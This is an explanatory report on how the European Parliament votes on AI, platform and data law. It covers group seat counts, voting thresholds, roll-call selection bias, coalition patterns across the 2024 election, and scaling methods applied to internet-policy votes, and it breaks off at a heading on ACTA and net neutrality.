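# European Parliament votes on AI, platforms and data: which coalitions last and what they forecast

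## How the European Parliament votes and what the record shows

Voters in the 27 EU member states directly elect the European Parliament every five years, most recently in June 2024. The Parliament passes EU laws together with the Council, which is made up of national ministers. These laws include the AI Act of 2024, which regulates artificial intelligence, and two 2022 laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In many votes, known as roll-call votes, the Parliament publishes each member's name and choice (for, against or abstention). These lists are the best available evidence of who sides with whom on digital law, but they are incomplete because of the way the chamber votes.

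### The political groups

Members sit with a political group, a Europe-wide alliance of national parties. Inside each group, the members of one national party form a national delegation. A group needs at least 23 members from at least seven member states, according to the European Parliament's *Seats by political group and country* (2024). Members without a group sit as non-attached, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that they are at a disadvantage when the Parliament allocates speaking time.

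| Group | Outlook | Seats, July 2024 | Seats, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right, Christian democrats and conservatives | 188 | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats ("the Socialists") | Centre-left, social democratic and labour parties | 136 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist right, opposed to further integration; its largest party is France's Rassemblement National | 84 | 85 |
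| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National-conservative right, including Brothers of Italy and Poland's Law and Justice | 78 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal and in favour of European integration | 77 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green parties, with some regionalist ones | 53 | 53 |
| The Left | Parties to the left of the Socialists, some of them communist | 46 | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right, led by Alternative for Germany | 25 | 27 |
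| Non-attached | No common line | 33 | 30 |
| Total | | 720 | 718 |

The 2024 column is the official count from the Parliament's opening session. The 2026 column comes from the June 2026 vote on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed parts of the AI Act and banned apps for making non-consensual sexual images. HowTheyVote.eu's page on that vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, lists the members of each group who voted and those who did not, which together make up the group's seats. Between the two counts, the EPP lost four seats and the ECR gained three, while the Socialists, Renew and the Greens had the same number. The EPP holds about a quarter of the seats, so it cannot win a vote alone, but almost any majority is hard to build without it.

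### From proposal to law

With a few exceptions, for instance in police cooperation, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law on AI, data or platforms. The Parliament can ask for a proposal, often in an own-initiative resolution, a non-binding text that it adopts without waiting for the Commission. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. A law on the most advanced AI models could therefore have the support of a large majority in the Parliament and still never reach a vote.

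The Parliament assigns a proposal to one committee, or to two jointly. A member called the rapporteur drafts the committee's changes; the Digital Omnibus on AI had two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew. The committee votes on the amendments and then on the whole text, and the result becomes the basis of the negotiating mandate, the Parliament's opening position for talks with the Council.

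The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) for 26 March records more than one way of reaching the mandate. On a regulation about returning migrants without a right to stay, members voted once, approving the decision to open negotiations by 389 votes to 206. On the Digital Omnibus on AI, they voted on a long series of amendments and then on the amended proposal.

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that ends, if it succeeds, in a provisional agreement. The agreed text returns to the chamber as a single amendment that replaces all the earlier text. In the June 2026 vote on the Digital Omnibus, this was amendment 118. Members accept or reject the whole compromise unless the chamber first decides to reopen the text. On 26 March, the chamber held a recorded vote on whether to reopen an anti-corruption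 law, just before voting on the agreement itself. The law is complete when the Council adopts the same wording.

A legislative file on AI, platforms or data can produce two different sets of votes. When Parliament sets its negotiating mandate, members choose between rival versions of a clause. At the end, they accept or reject a compromise that the larger groups have usually helped write. A group that lost every amendment vote at the mandate stage may still vote for the final law.

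### Two thresholds

The European Parliament usually decides by a majority of the votes cast, and under its *Rule 194* (2025) only votes for and against count. In June 2026, 423 members voted for the Digital Omnibus, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. HowTheyVote.eu puts support at 65% because it divides by all 654 members who took part. Under Rule 194, support was 88% (423 of 480), and 241 votes would have been enough to adopt the law. Low attendance does not by itself invalidate a vote. According to EU Monitor, the quorum is one third of the membership, but it is checked only if at least forty members ask.

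For certain decisions the treaties require a majority of all members, present or not. With 718 members that meant 360 votes. The Parliament needs this majority to elect the president of the Commission, to formally request a legislative proposal, and to amend or reject the Council's text at second reading, the stage a law reaches when the Parliament and the Council have not agreed at first reading. If fewer than 360 members vote to amend or reject the text, it stands, so an absent or abstaining member in effect helps the Council. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act all passed at first reading, after a trilogue, so the lower threshold applied to each. A contested law on frontier AI might go to second reading, where the number of supporters that was enough at first reading could fall short.

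### Which votes carry names

The European Parliament votes by show of hands by default, which leaves no record of how each member voted, according to its *How to follow the activities and votes of your MEP*. Votes on appointments are secret. For other decisions, a political group or one twentieth of the members can request a roll call.

The European Parliament made roll calls compulsory for final votes on legislation in 2009. In 2014 it extended the requirement to the single or final vote on any committee report, by 617 votes to 23 with 12 abstentions, according to its *EP Rules of Procedure, Rules 166 and 195(3)*. The 2014 reform also covered final votes in committee, but not votes on amendments. Since January 2017, no group may request more than 100 roll calls per session. *Requested or Required* (Broniecki and Høyland, 2023) traces this limit through two decades of changes to the rules.

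Groups can also change what the chamber votes on. They can ask for a separate vote on one of the committee's amendments, which takes it out of the package, or for a split vote. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 192* (2025), a split vote divides a text into parts that each have a distinct meaning, so a member can accept part of a sentence and reject the rest.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament held thirty roll calls on the Digital Omnibus on AI, and only the last was on the proposal as a whole. Three were separate votes on committee amendments, and amendment 87 came up in two parts. Four concerned Article 75 of the AI Act, on the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. Eight concerned Articles 111 and 113, which set the dates from which the Act's duties apply. A reader of the final tally alone would miss these disputes. The rest of the committee's package does not appear among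 the thirty roll calls, so members must have dealt with it without recording names.

Sometimes the roll-call record lacks the final vote as well. On 30 April 2026 members adopted a resolution on the Digital Markets Act by a show of hands, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts resolution calling on Commission to tighten up implementation* (2026). They called on the Commission to enforce the law properly, tighten control over AI-based search tools and cloud services, and resist pressure from third countries to weaken it. The groups disagree on these matters, so a list of names would have been useful. Roll calls are mandatory for committee reports but not for resolutions that groups table directly as motions, where names are recorded only if someone requests it.

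### Are the recorded votes a fair sample?

Political scientists have argued for about twenty years over whether roll calls are representative of all votes, because nearly everything they know about European groups and coalitions comes from them. Carrubba et al. (2004) concluded that the groups hid most of their legislative votes from voters. The same team found that, in votes from 1999 and 2000, four committees supplied about two thirds of roll calls but less than a third of all votes, and non-binding resolutions made up over three quarters of roll calls but under half of all votes.

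There are two main explanations for why a group would request a roll-call vote. Its leaders may want to discipline their own members, who find it harder to stray when their votes are public, or the group may want to advertise its position and expose a rival's divisions. Thierse (2016) leans towards the second explanation and treats the request as a minority right, useful to groups that do not support the committee's text. Trumm's survey in *Voting Procedures and Parliamentary Representation in the European Parliament* provides some direct evidence that publicity changes behaviour. Members were more likely to put their national party before their European group when the vote was not by roll call.

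Later studies were more reassuring. Kaniok and Mocek (2017), in *Roll Call Votes in the European Parliament*, examined every vote of 2013 and found that the old imbalance between laws and resolutions had shrunk to very weak differences. They attributed this to the Parliament's growing legislative power and the change in its rules. But their finding concerns the subjects of recorded votes, and members could still behave differently in recorded votes than in unrecorded ones even if the subjects are balanced.

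Hix, Noury and Roland (2018), in *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, used the 2009 reform, which put every final legislative vote on record, to test for such a bias. If groups had been requesting roll calls mainly when they were united, or to enforce unity, then unity on final votes should have dropped after the reform compared with other votes. On a scale where 1 means that all members of a group vote alike and 0 that they split evenly between for, against and abstention, average unity rose from 0.782 to 0.793 on final votes and from 0.760 to 0.788 on amendments. The difference between the two increases, about 0.02, was too small to distinguish from chance, and they judged the bias negligible. Nikoleta Yordanova and Monika Mühlböck had used the same reform to argue that unity rose, but Hix and colleagues could reproduce that result only with particular statistical choices.

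The pandemic provided a better test because the resulting change in vote recording covered amendments. Members voted remotely from May 2020 to March 2022, and the Parliament recorded nearly every vote by name so that they could check their own. *When all votes were recorded* (Broniecki and Høyland, 2023) puts the share of votes recorded by name at 88.7% for those months and 44.5% for the rest of the term. When almost every vote was public, Greens, Left and Socialist members looked less loyal to their groups, by between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations, while EPP members looked more loyal. The distance between supporters and opponents of European integration also shrank.

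A later paper, Broniecki and Høyland's *If all votes were recorded*, compares votes on amendments with final votes, which were recorded by name throughout. This removes any effect the pandemic had on both. The paper finds that the need to request roll calls makes the Parliament appear more competitive, and its members more loyal, than they are. The likely reason is that group leaders request roll calls and issue voting instructions only on the votes they care about.

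This design is stronger for amendments, but it does not refute Hix and colleagues on final votes. *Requested or Required*, which covers all votes from 2004 to 2023, also suggests that amendments and final votes differ. Where groups had recorded more of the votes on parts of a text, those votes showed wider margins and somewhat higher unity. Votes on whole texts showed no such pattern.

Recorded votes made up 21% of the total in the 2004–2009 term, 24% in the next and 30% in the one after. The share then rose to 64% in the first four years of the 2019–2024 term, largely because of remote voting. An apparent rise or fall in cooperation between two groups over those years may therefore come partly from the change in recording. The recorded share of part votes rose above 40% in some committees, including Internal Market and Civil Liberties, which handled the AI Act together, but changed little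 in Legal Affairs, the committee responsible for copyright.

For digital law, the record of final votes on reports is complete but shows relatively little disagreement. In the 2019–2023 data, the gap between the two sides was on average 110 votes wider on final votes than on votes about parts of a text. Conflict between the groups is more visible in amendment votes, but the record of those votes probably exaggerates both that conflict and the discipline within groups, perhaps most for the Greens and the Socialists.

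### Where the data come from

The European Parliament publishes the official plenary record on its *Results of votes* (2026) page, in two documents for each sitting. "Roll-call votes" lists members' votes by name, and "Results of votes" gives all the outcomes, including those of votes taken without recording names. Comparing them shows which votes are missing from the first. Members may submit corrections for two weeks after a session. The Parliament prints these beside the vote but does not change the result, so a count that includes corrections can differ slightly from the official one. Committees publish their own roll calls separately.

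HowTheyVote.eu turns these files into searchable pages with totals by group and by country. *How we make European Parliament roll-call votes more accessible* (2026), a February presentation by the site's makers, describes a service that has run since 2020, publishes results an hour after the vote and offers its data as a free download. The country totals are especially useful for digital legislation. They show that 57 of the 73 French members who voted on the Digital Omnibus abstained, which is tedious to work out from the official lists. For the Parliaments before 2009, Hix and his colleagues have published spreadsheets of the roll calls.

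EUmatrix interprets the voting record, mainly by counting how often each group is on the winning side and which groups vote together. After the session in which the Parliament adopted its resolution on the housing crisis, the EPP had won 94% of votes, the Socialists 85.2% and the Patriots 38.3%. The EPP had voted with the Socialists against the Patriots in 56.6% of cases, and with the Patriots against the Socialists in 14.7%. These percentages depend heavily on which votes the groups choose to put on record. The non-binding housing resolution had 154 roll calls, five times as many as the Digital Omnibus on AI had in March.

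## What makes a coalition durable

A voting coalition exists when the majorities of several political groups vote the same way. The groups need not have signed an agreement or spoken to each other. Researchers identify coalitions afterwards from published records of how each member voted. For each vote, they treat the option that most members of a group chose (for, against or abstention) as the group's position, then see which groups' positions match.

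The method works badly for divided groups. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 301 to 300 for a paragraph supporting majority voting at intermediate steps of EU accession talks. According to EU Matrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis*, 78 EPP members voted for the paragraph and 79 against, so the EPP counts as an opponent of a text that could not have passed without its members. Near-unanimous votes cause a different problem, because they count as evidence for every possible coalition. In the same session, all eight groups supported a resolution on public access to documents, which passed by 602 votes to 9.

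A coalition that has formed once may never form again. Four tests give some idea of whether it will last:

- It recurs across files, including files on unrelated subjects.
- It outlasts an election.
- It holds when its members have a real alternative, meaning another majority that they could join and win with.
- It holds on amendments as well as on final texts, where the groups have already settled most of their differences.

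Whether groups have a real alternative matters most for forecasting. Groups that stay together only because they lack other partners may split when the distribution of seats changes, as it did in 2024.

### Which majorities the seats allow

A majority of all 718 members is 360 votes.

| Groups | Seats, June 2026 | Margin over 360 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, Socialists, Renew | 397 | +37 |
| EPP, Socialists, Renew, Greens | 450 | +90 |
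| EPP, Socialists, Greens | 373 | +13 |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots, Sovereign Nations | 377 | +17 |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots | 350 | −10 |
| EPP, Renew, ECR | 342 | −18 |
| Socialists, Renew, Greens, The Left | 311 | −49 |
| Socialists, Renew, Greens, The Left, ECR | 392 | +32 |

The right-wing majority depends on Europe of Sovereign Nations because the EPP, the ECR and the Patriots together have 353 seats, seven short of a majority. That total includes the ECR's growth to 84 seats by July 2026, according to *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS).

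These sums count every member as present and voting with their group. Before the Parliament voted on Ursula von der Leyen's second term as Commission president, Verfassungsblog (2024) published projections with 10% and 15% of members defecting. If each coalition lost a tenth of its June 2026 seats, the centre coalition would have 357 votes and the right-wing majority 339. Losses on this scale are realistic, since the three centre groups began the term with 401 seats but only 370 members voted for von der Leyen's team of commissioners in November 2024. When the Parliament voted on a motion to dismiss the Commission in July 2025, 98 of the 136 Socialists and 57 of the 77 Renew members voted against it, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025).

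The EPP is in every workable majority because the other groups are too divided to form one without it. Members outside the EPP hold 534 seats, but the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left have only 311. Adding all 30 non-attached members would bring them to 341, still short of a majority. They would also need the ECR or the Patriots, and the five groups would have to agree on a text acceptable to both The Left and the nationalist right.

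The EPP is sometimes outvoted, usually on a single clause, because most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. In March 2026 the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left won an amendment on paid traineeships by 299 votes to 293. The EPP and all three groups to its right opposed it, but although they held 377 seats, they cast at most 293 votes against it. An amendment seeking €20 billion for poor children passed by 313 to 270 while most of the Patriots abstained.

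The best-known defeat came in January 2026, when the Parliament voted 334 to 324 to refer the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the Court of Justice. CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026) attributes the result to the far left, the Greens, the far right and some rebels from the centre, including Polish and French EPP members. That alliance could delay a treaty but would have had much more trouble writing one together.

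### How often each majority forms

EU Matrix's two headline rates, which cover votes up to March 2026, are based only on how the majorities of the EPP, the Socialists and the Patriots voted. The EPP and the Socialists voted together against the Patriots in 56.6% of votes, and the EPP and the Patriots voted together against the Socialists in 14.7%. The Socialists and the Patriots opposed the EPP in 2.8%, and all three groups voted alike in 23.6%. The remaining 2.3% may be votes in which one group mostly abstained.

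The EPP sided with the Socialists in about 79% of the votes where it had to choose between them and the Patriots. Including the votes on which all three agreed, the EPP and the Socialists voted together about 80% of the time. This is close to the estimate CEPS made in June 2026 that the three centre groups hold together in around 85% of votes.

Renew was on the winning side in 90.6% of votes, between the EPP and the Socialists. The Greens won 73.4%, The Left 58.5%, the ECR 51.9% and Sovereign Nations 31.4%. These rates overstate the influence of the lowest-ranked groups. Much of the Patriots' 38.3%, for example, must come from votes on which they, the EPP and the Socialists all agreed.

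Three-group categories also leave out what Renew and the ECR did, and the choice of groups changes the result. EU Matrix's *EP Plenary Vote Report (Early May 2025)* (2025) compared how often the EPP sided with the Socialists and with the ECR. In that session, the EPP voted with the Socialists against the ECR in 85% of cases and with the ECR against the Socialists in 15%. These figures add up to 100%, so they must exclude votes on which all three agreed. Comparing that 85% with the later 56.6% would wrongly suggest that the centre had collapsed. A single session can also change the rates. The session with the housing resolution raised the share of votes on which all three groups agreed from 21.9% to 23.6% for the whole term.

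Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026), in *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament*, avoided fixed categories and measured the distance between every pair of groups. Their study, done at the Greek think tank ELIAMEP and published by the Jacques Delors Institute, covers 221 roll calls up to 10 July 2025. They scored each member +1 for a vote in favour, −1 for a vote against and 0 for an abstention or absence, then averaged the scores within each group. For groups p and q over n votes, the distance is

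d = 10 × √( Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² ÷ 4n )

A distance of 0 means identical voting and 10 means complete opposition. Because the formula squares the differences, the distances are not percentages. Two groups that opposed each other completely on 6% of votes and agreed completely on the rest would be about 2.4 apart, which is the distance between the EPP and the Socialists.

The EPP was 1.38 from Renew, 3.00 from the ECR, 3.45 from the Greens, 5.37 from the Patriots and 6.38 from Sovereign Nations. The three centre groups were all within 2.40 of each other. On the right, the ECR and Sovereign Nations were 4.77 apart, so a majority that needs both would have to bridge a lot of disagreement.

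Papakostas and colleagues concluded that a relatively stable "governing coalition" of the EPP, the Socialists and Renew still dominated, with occasional help from the Greens. Using experts' ratings of the parties, they also found that distance in voting correlated more strongly with distance on European integration (0.82) than with distance between left and right (0.56). This fits the EPP's position, since the experts place it nearer to the ECR than to the Socialists on left and right, but far nearer to the Socialists on integration.

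The measure counts absence as a neutral vote, which makes groups look further apart than they are. If 90% of one group and 70% of another vote in favour and everyone else is absent, the two groups differ by 0.2 although nobody disagreed. The sample is also small. EU Matrix's *Coalition and legislative trends in the new, fragmented EP* (2025) covered 1,200 roll calls by April 2025, so the sample's 221 must leave out most votes on amendments, where the groups disagree.

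### Across the 2024 election

Verger, Brack and Marié (2024), in *Would a shift to the right in the elections*, analysed roll calls from the two previous terms, up to the eve of the 2024 election. The centre coalition won 72% of votes in both 2014–2019 and 2019–2024. Majorities led by the EPP on the right slipped from 12% to 11%, while those led by the Socialists on the left rose from 14% to 15%. The centre kept its share even though the EPP and the Socialists lost their joint majority in the 2019 election and came to depend on Renew.

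In 2019–2024 the coalition adopted 95% of legislative reports, but it decided only 58% of the amendments to economic laws and 63% of those to environmental laws. In the November 2023 votes on a regulation to cut pesticide use, it decided 16% of the amendments, while the right won 51% and the left 33%.

When the centre split, the EPP already leaned right. In those votes it sided with the ECR 78% of the time, with the far-right Identity and Democracy group 73% (up from 48% in the previous term) and with Renew only 38% (down from 54%). But the right did not have enough seats for a majority. On environmental law in particular, Renew often joined the left and the EPP lost, as it did in 2023 on cars' carbon emissions, nature restoration and companies' responsibility for their suppliers.

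Migration votes show that a high rate of agreement in one term may not continue once the seats change. In 2019–2024 the centre decided 88% of the amendments on migration law, a higher share than on the economy or the environment. Verger and colleagues gave two reasons: Renew and the ECR were too far apart to form a right-wing majority, and the centre groups had agreed to treat the migration laws as one package. After the 2024 election the EPP no longer needed Renew for a right-wing majority. CEPS found that on migration files in the present term the EPP has voted more often with the ECR and the Patriots than with the Socialists or Renew.

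### Two readings of the present Parliament

SIEPS makes the best case that the centre still governs, based on 5,282 roll calls from July 2024 to June 2026. The EPP continued to work mainly with the Socialists and Renew, and often with the Greens, and most votes rested on broad compromises. CEPS adds that all votes on the EU's budget rely on the centre. SIEPS calls the radical right fragmented and an unreliable partner. For example, the ECR and the Patriots overwhelmingly supported the October 2026 recommendation on relations with China, while Sovereign Nations overwhelmingly opposed it.

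The right-wing majority has also won votes on individual clauses in texts that Parliament then rejected. On a resolution about the EU's 2025 budget, the EPP and the groups to its right passed strict amendments on migration, and the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left then voted the text down. In March 2026, the EPP, the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations passed a paragraph on border protection by 290 to 258 in a resolution on the European Ombudsman's annual report. In the final vote, most ECR and Sovereign Nations members abstained, and the resolution failed by 233 to 250.

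Those who think the right-wing majority has become a standing option cite legislation as evidence. CEPS, which calls this majority "a regular option", traces it from a symbolic resolution on Venezuela to the weakening of rules on deforestation and companies' sustainability duties, and then to migration. The campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) counted 19 votes between the 2024 election and March 2026 in which the EPP voted alongside far-right groups. That is a small share of several thousand roll calls, but campaigners and political groups care more about a few binding laws than about hundreds of amendments to a housing resolution.

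*A vote on EU-China lays bare shifting divisions* (von Ondarza, 2026), the most recent monthly count, covers the 53 final votes of October 2026. About 75% passed with support from almost the whole chamber. Four passed on the votes of the EPP, the Socialists and Renew alone. Twice as many, eight or about 15%, passed on the votes of the EPP and several far-right groups, sometimes with Renew. The EPP was on the losing side once that month. One month is a small sample, and the three centre groups were also central to the majorities in the 75%.

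The disagreement is largely about leverage, which a list of votes does not record. In April 2025 EU Matrix judged that the EPP mainly used its right-wing option as a threat in negotiations with the centre-left and carried it out only when those negotiations failed. SIEPS also thinks the option has strengthened the EPP's hand, above all on environmental regulation, migration and business policy. If so, the centre coalition can go on winning 80% or 85% of votes while its compromises move to the right. A vote count can still show how readily the EPP carries out the threat.

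### The sustainability vote of November 2025

The vote concerned the directives on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence, which require companies to disclose and examine their effects on the environment, workers and human rights. The Parliament had adopted its position on due diligence in June 2023 without the EPP. In November 2025 the EPP proposed cutting back both laws and won by 382 votes to 249 with the support of the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations, as Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* reported.

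The right-wing majority was a fallback here. The committee had produced a compromise, and Pascal Canfin of Renew condemned the EPP's choice of partners but also blamed the left and pro-EU parties for rejecting that compromise. This fits EU Matrix's account, in which the EPP threatens to vote with the right and does so when talks with the centre fail.

The EPP needed the Patriots not to oppose the proposal, but it could have done without Sovereign Nations. In July 2025 the four groups had 379 seats between them, so at least three of the 382 votes in favour came from elsewhere. Even if all 27 Sovereign Nations members had switched from voting for to voting against, the proposal would still have passed, by 355 to 276. If all 85 Patriots had switched, it would have failed by 297 to 334, but it would have passed if they had abstained. The table of seats makes Sovereign Nations look indispensable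 because it assumes a full chamber, which this vote did not have.

The majority lasted through the negotiations with the Council. On 16 December 2025 the Parliament voted for the simplified reporting rules by 428 to 218, 46 more votes in favour than in November. SIEPS lists this vote among those in which the EPP turned right.

On 17 June, the right-wing majority passed the Return Regulation, a migration law on which the Parliament had voted to open negotiations in March 2026, by 418 to 218. *Come l’estrema destra ha conquistato il parlamento europeo* (Accardo, 2026) describes it as the first law that the EPP and the far-right groups prepared together and then passed without the traditional majority. The EPP's leader, Manfred Weber, denied knowing of alleged WhatsApp contacts between his group's staff and far-right parties before a key migration vote. According to The Good Lobby, the EPP still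 maintains that it has no formal pact with any of the three groups. The right-wing majority has formed on several subjects and held in votes on final laws, but it has not yet faced an election.

The centre groups are now trying to settle whether the EPP may keep working with both the centre and the right. In January 2027 the Parliament redistributes its offices for the second half of the term. The EPP would prefer an agreement on posts alone, while the Socialists want policy commitments that limit its ties to the right, according to EU Matrix's *European Parliament*. The Socialists and Renew suspended the talks on 25 November 2026 after the EPP again sided with the far right, Euronews reported in *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

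### The technological sovereignty report

The EPP has more often stayed with the centre on digital policy. EU Matrix found in April 2025 that the EPP sided with the centre-left more often than with the right on most topics, including digital ones. The technological sovereignty report is a good test of this, because a member of Sovereign Nations was in charge of it.

Sarah Knafo, a French member of that group, was the rapporteur for an own-initiative report on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Members of the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens wrote their own complete text and tabled it as a single amendment to hers. On 3 June 2025 the Industry Committee adopted it by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions. It called for a European industrial policy covering AI, cloud services, data centres, networks and satellites, and for a European "public digital infrastructure" with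 money from the next long-term budget. In *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty*, Stieffatre quotes Michał Kobosko of Renew as saying that the document bore "no trace of her work". Knafo still welcomed the adoption and asked the Parliament to go further.

The full Parliament approved the report in January 2026 by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. The four groups behind the text cast 373 votes in favour and one against, with two abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* page. The ECR voted 58 to 4 in favour, and 19 of the 23 Sovereign Nations members who took part supported the text that had replaced their colleague's. Among the Patriots, 50 abstained and 28 voted against. Most of The Left voted against.

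The EPP could have amended Knafo's draft with the groups to its right, but it chose to work with the centre. It gave up little by doing so, because the report is not binding and refusing to work from a Sovereign Nations text is an easy way to keep the far right at a distance. In the sustainability vote, which involved laws that companies wanted changed, the EPP accepted far-right votes. A binding digital law that promises to lighten companies' obligations would probably resemble that case more closely than this one.

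## Lines of division in votes on platforms and data

Counting coalitions shows which groups voted together but not what divided them from the others. Political scientists therefore look for lines of division, which are lasting disagreements that split members the same way across many votes. The most familiar in Europe is between left and right on the economy. Others are between civil liberties and law and order, and between supporters and opponents of European integration. Researchers have looked for these lines in votes on digital policy in four Parliaments since 1999 and reached different conclusions.

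### From votes to a map

The usual technique, scaling, turns a list of votes into a map. A computer program estimates each member's position, called an ideal point, only from how that member voted, so members who nearly always vote alike end up close together. Each roll call becomes a cutting line, and the program adjusts the points and lines to put supporters on one side and opponents on the other as far as it can. On a one-dimensional map, the members are in a row and each cutting line is a point between two of them.

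One or two dimensions are usually enough to describe how members vote, although the subjects range from fishing quotas to data centres. Heermann (2024), in *Civil liberties or economic freedom?*, gives the standard explanation that parties bundle their positions into packages so that voters can predict what they will do. Someone who knows a party's positions on a few subjects can therefore guess most of the rest.

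The two best-known programs differ in how they treat members who end up on the wrong side of a line. Optimal Classification counts these errors and looks for the arrangement with the fewest, so a member just over the line counts the same as one at the far edge of the map. NOMINATE works with probabilities. Its inventors, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, gave each outcome of a vote its own place on the map and assumed that members prefer the nearer outcome, with some random error. In the version that researchers use most for a single parliament, the probability that a member votes in favour is

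P(for) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(d₁) − u(d₂)]))

Here d₁ is the member's distance from the outcome if the text passes, and d₂ is the distance if it fails. The function u is bell-shaped and falls as distance grows, and β sets how much distance matters relative to chance. A member on the cutting line has a one-half probability of voting for the text. NOMINATE searches for the arrangement that makes the observed votes most probable, so an unexpected vote by a member far from the line usually counts more than one by a member close to it.

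Heermann chose Optimal Classification because it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. This suits the European Parliament, where members of a national delegation who break with their group tend to do so together, so their errors are not independent.

A third technique is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which votes vary most. In *Changing Voting Dimensions in the European Parliament, 2004-2021*, Cheysson and Fraccaroli applied it to votes scored as Papakostas and colleagues did, with 0 for both abstentions and absences. They also ran the other programs on the same data, and the results correlated highly with their own. The choice of program therefore probably matters less than the choice of votes.

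These programs produce axes without names, and which end is left and which is right is arbitrary. Heermann fixed the direction by requiring a member of Italy's Lega Nord to sit at the positive end of both axes, but the program still turned the vertical axis upside down for 2009–2014, so he flipped it back. The names come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate Europe's parties on scales such as economic left to right. Researchers test how well these ratings predict where the parties' delegations sit on the map, and name each axis after the scale that predicts it best. If members were arguing about something the experts never rated, the axis therefore gets the name of the closest scale in the survey.

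### How a map can mislead

Take an invented parliament of five members that votes on four texts.

| Vote | Left | Socialist | Liberal | Christian Democrat | Nationalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban targeted advertising | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Require consent for tracking | For | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Treat all internet traffic equally | For | For | For | Against | Against |
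| Final compromise | Against | For | For | For | Against |

If the members are placed in the order of the table, a cutting point separates the two sides perfectly in each of the first three votes. No cutting point can do this in the vote on the final compromise, because members at both ends opposed those in the middle. The best cut there separates the Left member from everyone else, which misplaces the Nationalist. Overall, these cuts classify 19 of 20 choices correctly, compared with 13 if everyone is assumed to vote with the majority.

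Now suppose the parliament votes on two more compromises and splits the same way. The original order produces three errors in 30 choices. Moving the Nationalist between the Left member and the Socialist reduces the errors to two, and no other order does better. The best one-dimensional map now places the Nationalist to the left of the Socialist, although the Nationalist has never voted for anything.

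The Left member may have rejected the compromises as too weak, while the Nationalist may have thought the EU should not legislate on the matter at all. The roll call records both votes as "against". A second dimension would remove every error by placing the three centre members above a horizontal line and the other two below it. A researcher might then call the vertical axis "for or against European integration", but that would describe only the Nationalist's reason.

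A high rate of correctly classified votes does not rule out this problem, particularly when most results are lopsided. The two main dimensions that Cheysson and Fraccaroli found classify about 93% of votes correctly. But the Digital Services Act passed by 539 votes to 54, so guessing that everyone voted for it would be right 91% of the time without using either dimension.

### Internet policy from 1999 to 2014

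Heermann searched the 18,905 roll calls of three Parliaments for texts on internet policy and kept every vote on those texts. He found 553 votes: 72 for 1999–2004, 206 for 2004–2009 and 275 for 2009–2014. Most concerned copyright, privacy or telecommunications, and a few dealt with subjects such as cybersecurity and online commerce.

He wanted to know whether members treated these votes as a question of economic regulation or of civil liberties, since internet laws often involve both. A duty to filter pirated music, for example, costs companies money and also restricts what people can upload. Most parties' votes do little to distinguish the two explanations, because in Western Europe the economic left is usually culturally liberal as well. The liberal group, called Renew since 2019, is the exception because it is right-wing on the economy and liberal on culture. The liberals should have sided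 with the EPP if members saw internet policy as economics, and with the Socialists if they saw it as civil liberties.

On Heermann's maps, the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals form one cluster in the centre, except in 2009–2014, when they form three. Some liberal parties sit to the left of most social democratic ones in all three terms, so the horizontal axis probably does not measure economic position.

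Heermann used the expert ratings to predict each national delegation's average position on that axis. His broad cultural scale, GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. From 2004 he could also use two narrower scales, one for deregulation and one for civil liberties versus law and order. The figures below show how far a one-point difference in rating moves a delegation along an axis from −1 to 1. Each model includes one pair of scales and controls for views on European integration, region and membership of the national government.

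| Term | Delegations | Economic left–right | GAL–TAN | Deregulation | Law and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 93 | 0.079 | 0.106 | – | – |
| 2004–2009 | 122 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| 2009–2014 | 123 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.061 |

The cultural scale has the larger effect in every pair, and the models with the broad scales explain between 65% and 73% of the differences between delegations. Heermann concluded that the divide between civil liberties and law and order explains the votes better than economics does. The economic scales also matter, though, and the gap between the cultural and economic effects is clear only in 2009–2014. In 2004–2009 the effects of the narrow scales differ by 0.018, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance. European integration best explains the vertical axis in all three terms.

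His count of coalitions, again based on how each group's majority voted, is easier to interpret.

| Term | EPP, Socialists and liberals | EPP and Socialists | Socialists and liberals | EPP and liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 50 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2004–2009 | 129 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| 2009–2014 | 150 | 23 | 78 | 21 |

The EPP, the Socialists and the liberals all agreed in 69% of the internet votes of the first term but only 55% in the last term. In 2009–2014 the liberals voted with the Socialists against the EPP 78 times, and with the EPP against the Socialists 21 times.

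A few disputed texts produced many of those 78 votes, so they are not 78 separate disagreements. Every centre-left alliance on copyright in that term came from votes on a single treaty. The count also includes votes that the alliance lost.

### ACTA and net neutrality

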